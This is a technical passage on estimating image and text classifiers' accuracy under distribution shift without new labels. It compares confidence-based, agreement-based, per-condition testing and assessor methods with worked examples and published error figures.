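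Engineers who have labelled data from other shifts can also fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from this *difference of confidences* (DoC). If accuracy fell 1.5 times as much as mean confidence on a set of artificial corruptions, the prediction for the same photographs becomes 0.90 − 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.72. Guillory and colleagues fitted such lines on corrupted ImageNet pictures and tested them on natural shifts, as they had done with distances. The average error was 5.0 percentage points with the fitted line and 7.2 without it, compared with 9.2 when mean confidence itself was the prediction.

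The fitted line was less useful for a network trained on artificial corruptions, probably because such training changes how corruption affects confidence. On photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the prediction error was 38.9 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions lowered the error to 29.3 points, which is still too large for most decisions.

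Garg and colleagues compared several methods that need no labels from other shifts. The table gives their average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which two separately trained networks give different labels. ATC here uses negative entropy as its score.

| Test | DoC, no fitted line | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
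| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes under shift | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its predictions were much less accurate for new kinds of animal than for familiar kinds under shift. Garg and colleagues also fitted a line for DoC on the familiar kinds and applied it to the new ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC in the same test.

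The proof that ATC works covers only a simple case, in which a classifier uses one feature that always indicates the correct class and another that tends to accompany that class, as grass might accompany dogs. If a new condition changes only how often the second feature matches the class, ATC predicts the accuracy correctly. If the first feature's values also shrink towards the boundary between the classes, ATC's prediction is too high.

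### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can hide large differences in accuracy between classes. Suppose a network labels 900 validation photographs "dog", with 95% of them right, and 100 "cat", with 45% right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. At a shelter where it labels half the animals "cat", its accuracy would be 70% if the accuracy for each label stayed the same. Separate thresholds for the two labels would predict this drop, but a single threshold chosen to match the overall 90% might not.

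*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 197 shifts in three image tasks with very unequal classes. One task was classifying skin lesions in pictures from seven other institutions. The average error was 10.4 points for DoC and 4.4 for ATC. Using a separate ATC threshold for each predicted class lowered the error to 3.5, and adding temperature scaling lowered it to 2.9. The paper's tool, MOVAL, averages several such estimates and had an error of 3.1, so averaging did not improve on the best single method for predicting accuracy.

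Separate thresholds helped less when the mix of classes changed drastically. When the test contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, they reduced the average error across methods from 27.0 to 21.7 points. MOVAL's developers intend it mainly for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site. They warn against relying on it when patients come from a different population or doctors have changed how they assign labels. For severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

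### Accuracy on a line

The methods so far use one network at a time. Results from many networks can show how a condition affects accuracy in general. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on familiar data. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line once both accuracies had been converted with the *probit* function Φ⁻¹:

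Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The probit is its inverse, so it maps accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% to about 0, 1 and 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracy has little room to rise.

A simple model could explain such a line. Suppose the inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same spread in every direction. A linear classifier's accuracy is then Φ(m/σ), where m is the distance from a class mean to the classifier's boundary and σ is the standard deviation. If the shift multiplies all such distances by α and the standard deviation by γ, the new accuracy is Φ(αm/(γσ)). The probit of the new accuracy is α/γ times the probit of the old accuracy for every classifier, so all the points lie on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, accuracies of 95%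 and 90% under the familiar condition become about 88% and 82% under the new one.

Researchers usually measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains. R² was 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, 0.940 for changed brightness and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models with different architectures, amounts of training data and training times lay on the same line.

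There were important exceptions:

- **Tissue from another hospital.** On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Since the task has two classes, 50% is no better than guessing.
- **Pixel noise.** Adding independent Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the pictures gave 0.93, as the Gaussian model predicts, because it preserves the relative spread in each direction.
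- **Pretrained models.** For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Finding the line requires labelled data from the new condition. Anyone with that data could test a new network on it directly, so the line is most useful when others have published results but the images are private.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) looked for the same pattern in nine *tabular foundation models*. Developers pretrain these models on many tables, and users then supply labelled rows as context instead of training the model again. The study tested them on loan repayment, children's blood lead levels and voter turnout, and measured AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and models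 that did better on familiar data tended to do better on new data.

This is weak evidence for a precise linear trend. Loza and colleagues judged the trend from scatter plots of at most nine points and gave no correlation. On the turnout data, two of the models needed too many resources to run. On the loan data, two models with middling results on familiar cases had the best results on new ones. An engineer could use the trend to choose which models to try first, but not to predict a model's score.

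### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without labels from the new condition. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires only unlabelled inputs. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks usually lay on nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore estimate a and b from agreement rates and use them to predict a network's accuracy under the new condition from its accuracy under the familiar one.

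Suppose three networks form these pairs:

| Pair | Agreement on familiar photographs | Agreement on foggy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 93% | 85% |
| A and C | 88% | 77% |
| B and C | 84% | 72% |

After the probit conversion, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.95 and an offset of −0.37. If network A is right on 90% of familiar photographs, its converted accuracy is 1.28. The line then gives 0.95 × 1.28 − 0.37 = 0.85, and Φ(0.85) gives a predicted accuracy in fog of 80%. As with ensembles, two networks can agree on a wrong answer. The method partly allows for this by using the change in agreement between conditions rather than treating agreement as accuracy.

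A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement rates under the new condition. It needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved at different stages of a single training run. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with those of ATC and DoC without a fitted line. The first column shows how closely the agreement rates followed a line.

| Shift | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC | DoC |
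|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |

Unlike ATC and DoC, this method has a warning sign that it may be unreliable, which is a low R² for agreement. An engineer can calculate this R² before labelling anything, and it is low for the wildlife and tissue data. The warning sign relies on an observed regularity, not a proof, and Baek and colleagues found that the two lines match only for neural networks. For random forests and other older methods, agreement can follow a line with a different slope from that of accuracy.

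A high R² does not guarantee a small error either. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applied the method to large pretrained models after fine-tuning and left out shifts on which agreement was poorly correlated. The average error was 2% of the true accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures but 14–15% on corrupted ImageNet pictures. For a model whose true accuracy is 40%, a 15% error is 6 percentage points.

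### How well do the methods rank models?

The largest comparison is Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, with 1,444 trained models, 29 datasets and 10 prediction methods. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The table shows three of the methods and the average of all ten.

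| Dataset | ATC | DoC | Agreement | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.746 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.565 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.435 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.328 |
| Tissue, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.185 |
| Faces, blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.042 |
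| Chest X-rays, ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.248 |

ATC exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, and agreement exceeded it on 20. No method exceeded 0.7 on CelebA or on iWildCam and TerraInc, which are both sets of wildlife photographs. Most methods did much better on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most, than on natural shifts.

The averages somewhat understate how well the methods work. One of the ten, Meta-Distribution Energy, had a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets, often a strong one. Its score mostly ranks the models backwards, so reversing its sign would make it useful on many datasets. Excluding this method raises the average on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.746 to 0.92, but lowers the average on CheXpert from −0.248 to −0.34, because CheXpert is one of the six datasets where the method's correlation was positive.

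Predicted accuracies can correlate highly with true accuracies and still be wrong. If three models have true accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% and a method predicts 90%, 80% and 70%, ρ is 1 although every prediction is 30 points too high. Such predictions are enough to choose the best of the three models, but not to decide whether it is good enough to use. Because ρ compares models on one dataset, it also does not test whether a method can predict that a single model will do worse in fog than in rain.

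The faces and X-rays are difficult because the networks learn misleading shortcuts. Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. ATC cannot detect such confident mistakes. When Yu and colleagues tested the methods separately on each class of another dataset that has no such shortcut, the failure disappeared.

These failures have led to methods that use evidence from outside the network being tested. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a network's own outputs become increasingly unreliable under shift, and adds guidance from a general-purpose pretrained model. This can help if the pretrained model does not make the same mistakes as the network.

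### Testing each condition separately

The most direct way to estimate a network's accuracy in fog is to label some foggy photographs and test the network on them. If it is right on 82 of 100, the estimate is 82%, but another 100 photographs would probably give a slightly different figure. Miller and colleagues show this uncertainty with *Clopper–Pearson intervals*. For 82 of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 73%, the accuracy at which 82 or more correct answers would have a 2.5% probability, to about 89%, the accuracy at which 82 or fewer would have that probability.

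With 820 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval narrows to roughly 80–84%. Ten times as many labels make it only about a third as wide. Demonstrating high reliability takes many labels. Even 100 correct answers out of 100 give a lower end of 96.4%, and raising that to 99.9% would take about 3,700 answers without a mistake.

The calculation assumes independent trials drawn from the condition of interest. A hundred frames from one foggy drive show similar roads and the same fog, so they contain less information than a hundred photographs from different days. Suppose instead that the frames come from ten drives and, in the extreme case, the model gets either every frame in a drive right or every frame wrong. The test then has only ten independent trials, and success on eight of them gives an interval from 44% to 97%.

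Separate results also show differences that a combined figure hides. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested two text classifiers on examples containing a cue about actors that had been correlated with the label in training. One was trained normally and the other with invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to discourage relying on such cues.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
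|---|---|---|
| No cue | 76% | 72% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87% | 73% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57% | 67% |

If the three conditions are equally common, the ordinary classifier has higher overall accuracy (73% versus 70%). The other classifier would still be better for a user whose inputs often contradict the cue. Accuracy under one condition does not predict accuracy under the others, and the tester has to know about the cue to separate the conditions.

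The number of conditions grows quickly as factors are combined. Five kinds of weather, four light levels and ten types of road make 200 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would require 20,000 labels. Engineers can reduce the number of labels by assuming that similar conditions give similar accuracies.

### Fitting a curve to fog or brightness

When an engineer can measure a condition on a scale, test results at a few levels can predict accuracy at others. A common choice is the logistic curve

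accuracy(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · f)))

where f is the density of the fog and the test results determine a and b. Suppose a network is right on 95% of photographs at density 0, 88% at density 1 and 73% at density 2. These results fit a = 3 and b = 1. A straight line also fits them to within 3 points, a difference that tests with 100 photographs per level could easily miss.

| Fog density | Logistic curve | Straight line |
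|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 74% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 27% | 52% |

The choice of curve hardly affects predictions between the tested levels. At twice the highest tested density, the two curves' predictions differ by 25 points, and the data don't support one over the other. Adding tests at density 4 would distinguish between the curves much better than adding more at density 1.

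The scale also has to capture what makes the task difficult. In equally dense fog, a dog thirty metres away is harder to recognise than one three metres away, so a curve fitted to density alone applies only to photographs with a mix of distances similar to those used to fit it. The engineer could add distance to the formula, but this would require more tests. Software can add fog to photographs that are already labelled, so they don't need new labels, but real fog may also come with wet roads and headlights that the software leaves out.

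### Predicting by place

A robot that repeats the same routes can predict how well its perception system will work at each place from its performance there on earlier visits. *Learn from Experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2018) presents two probabilistic models for doing this. One uses only the place, while the other also gives more weight to past visits when the place looked similar. The robot then had to decide where along a route to offer autonomous driving.

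A simplified calculation shows why appearance matters. Suppose a detector found all 40 pedestrians at a junction on sunny visits and 6 of 10 on a foggy one. Its overall detection rate is 46 of 50, or 92%. If today is foggy and each sunny observation gets a tenth of the weight of a foggy one, the weighted rate is 10 of 14, or 71%.

On 60 kilometres of urban driving data, both models reduced the number of wrong decisions to offer or deny autonomy, for two pedestrian detectors. Using appearance made the predictions more accurate. The approach can capture causes that nobody has identified, such as a confusing shop window, because it needs only past results from that place. But it can't make a specific prediction for a street the robot has never visited, and old results may mislead after engineers update the detector.

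### Assessors and ability scales

Language models receive too many kinds of question for a separate test of each. In *Training on the Test Set* (2022), Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed training a second model, called an *assessor*, on the results of past tests. Its input describes an AI system and a question, and its output is the probability that the system will succeed:

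assessor(system, question) ≈ P(success | system, question)

The assessor can make this prediction before the system answers, so it does not depend on the system's own confidence. The average of its predictions over questions typical of a condition is the predicted accuracy for that condition. However, an assessor trained on raw question text may learn which topics were easy in old tests, which may not help with new tests.

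*Ability scales* are meant to describe questions in terms that still apply under new conditions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 of them. Written rubrics define levels of demand for abilities such as reasoning and for several kinds of knowledge, and a language model applies the rubrics to each question. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

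Suppose a simplified version has one scale, a system has an ability of 3.5, and its chance of success on a question with demand d is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 · (3.5 − d)))

This gives 90% at level 2, 68% at level 3 and 10% at level 5. If 60% of the questions in a new exam are at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 10% at level 5, the predicted accuracy is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 75%. This prediction doesn't require knowing the answers to the exam.

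Zhou and colleagues tested the approach with 15 language models and 63 tasks. An assessor that used only the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that used text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. The scales can miss causes of failure that no rubric describes, such as an unusual file format. Estimating a new system's abilities also requires test results from that system.

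*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) applies a related idea to whole datasets by training an evaluator to predict a model's performance on new, unlabelled data. The evaluator compares summary measurements of the model on this data with those on the model's training data. It also aims to give an interval that contains the true performance with a chosen probability. This interval is trustworthy only if the new case resembles the ones the evaluator learned from.

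### What labels buy

The methods differ most in the labels they require and in how far their predictions can reach beyond the labelled cases.

| Method | Labels needed | Where it can reasonably be applied |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, or DoC without a fitted line | Validation inputs like the training data | Shifts that leave the link between confidence and correctness largely intact |
| DoC with a fitted line | The same, plus several other labelled shifts | Shifts similar to those used for the line |
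| Accuracy on a line | Results of other models under the new condition | Similar models under the same condition |
| Agreement on a line | Validation inputs like the training data | Shifts on which agreement follows a line |
| Separate test | Inputs from the condition itself | That condition only |
| Fitted curve | Inputs at several levels of the condition | Levels between those tested |
| Record by place | Past results at the same places | Return visits in similar circumstances |
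| Assessor with ability scales | The system's graded answers to many questions | New tasks whose demands the tests covered |

An engineer can check a prediction made without new labels against a small labeled test. Suppose ATC predicts 75% accuracy at a new hospital, and doctors label 50 randomly chosen scans. If the network is right on 38 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 62–87%, which is consistent with the prediction but too wide to confirm it precisely. If it is right on only 29, the interval is about 43–72%, so the prediction is probably too high, and the hospital should label more scans before relying on the network.
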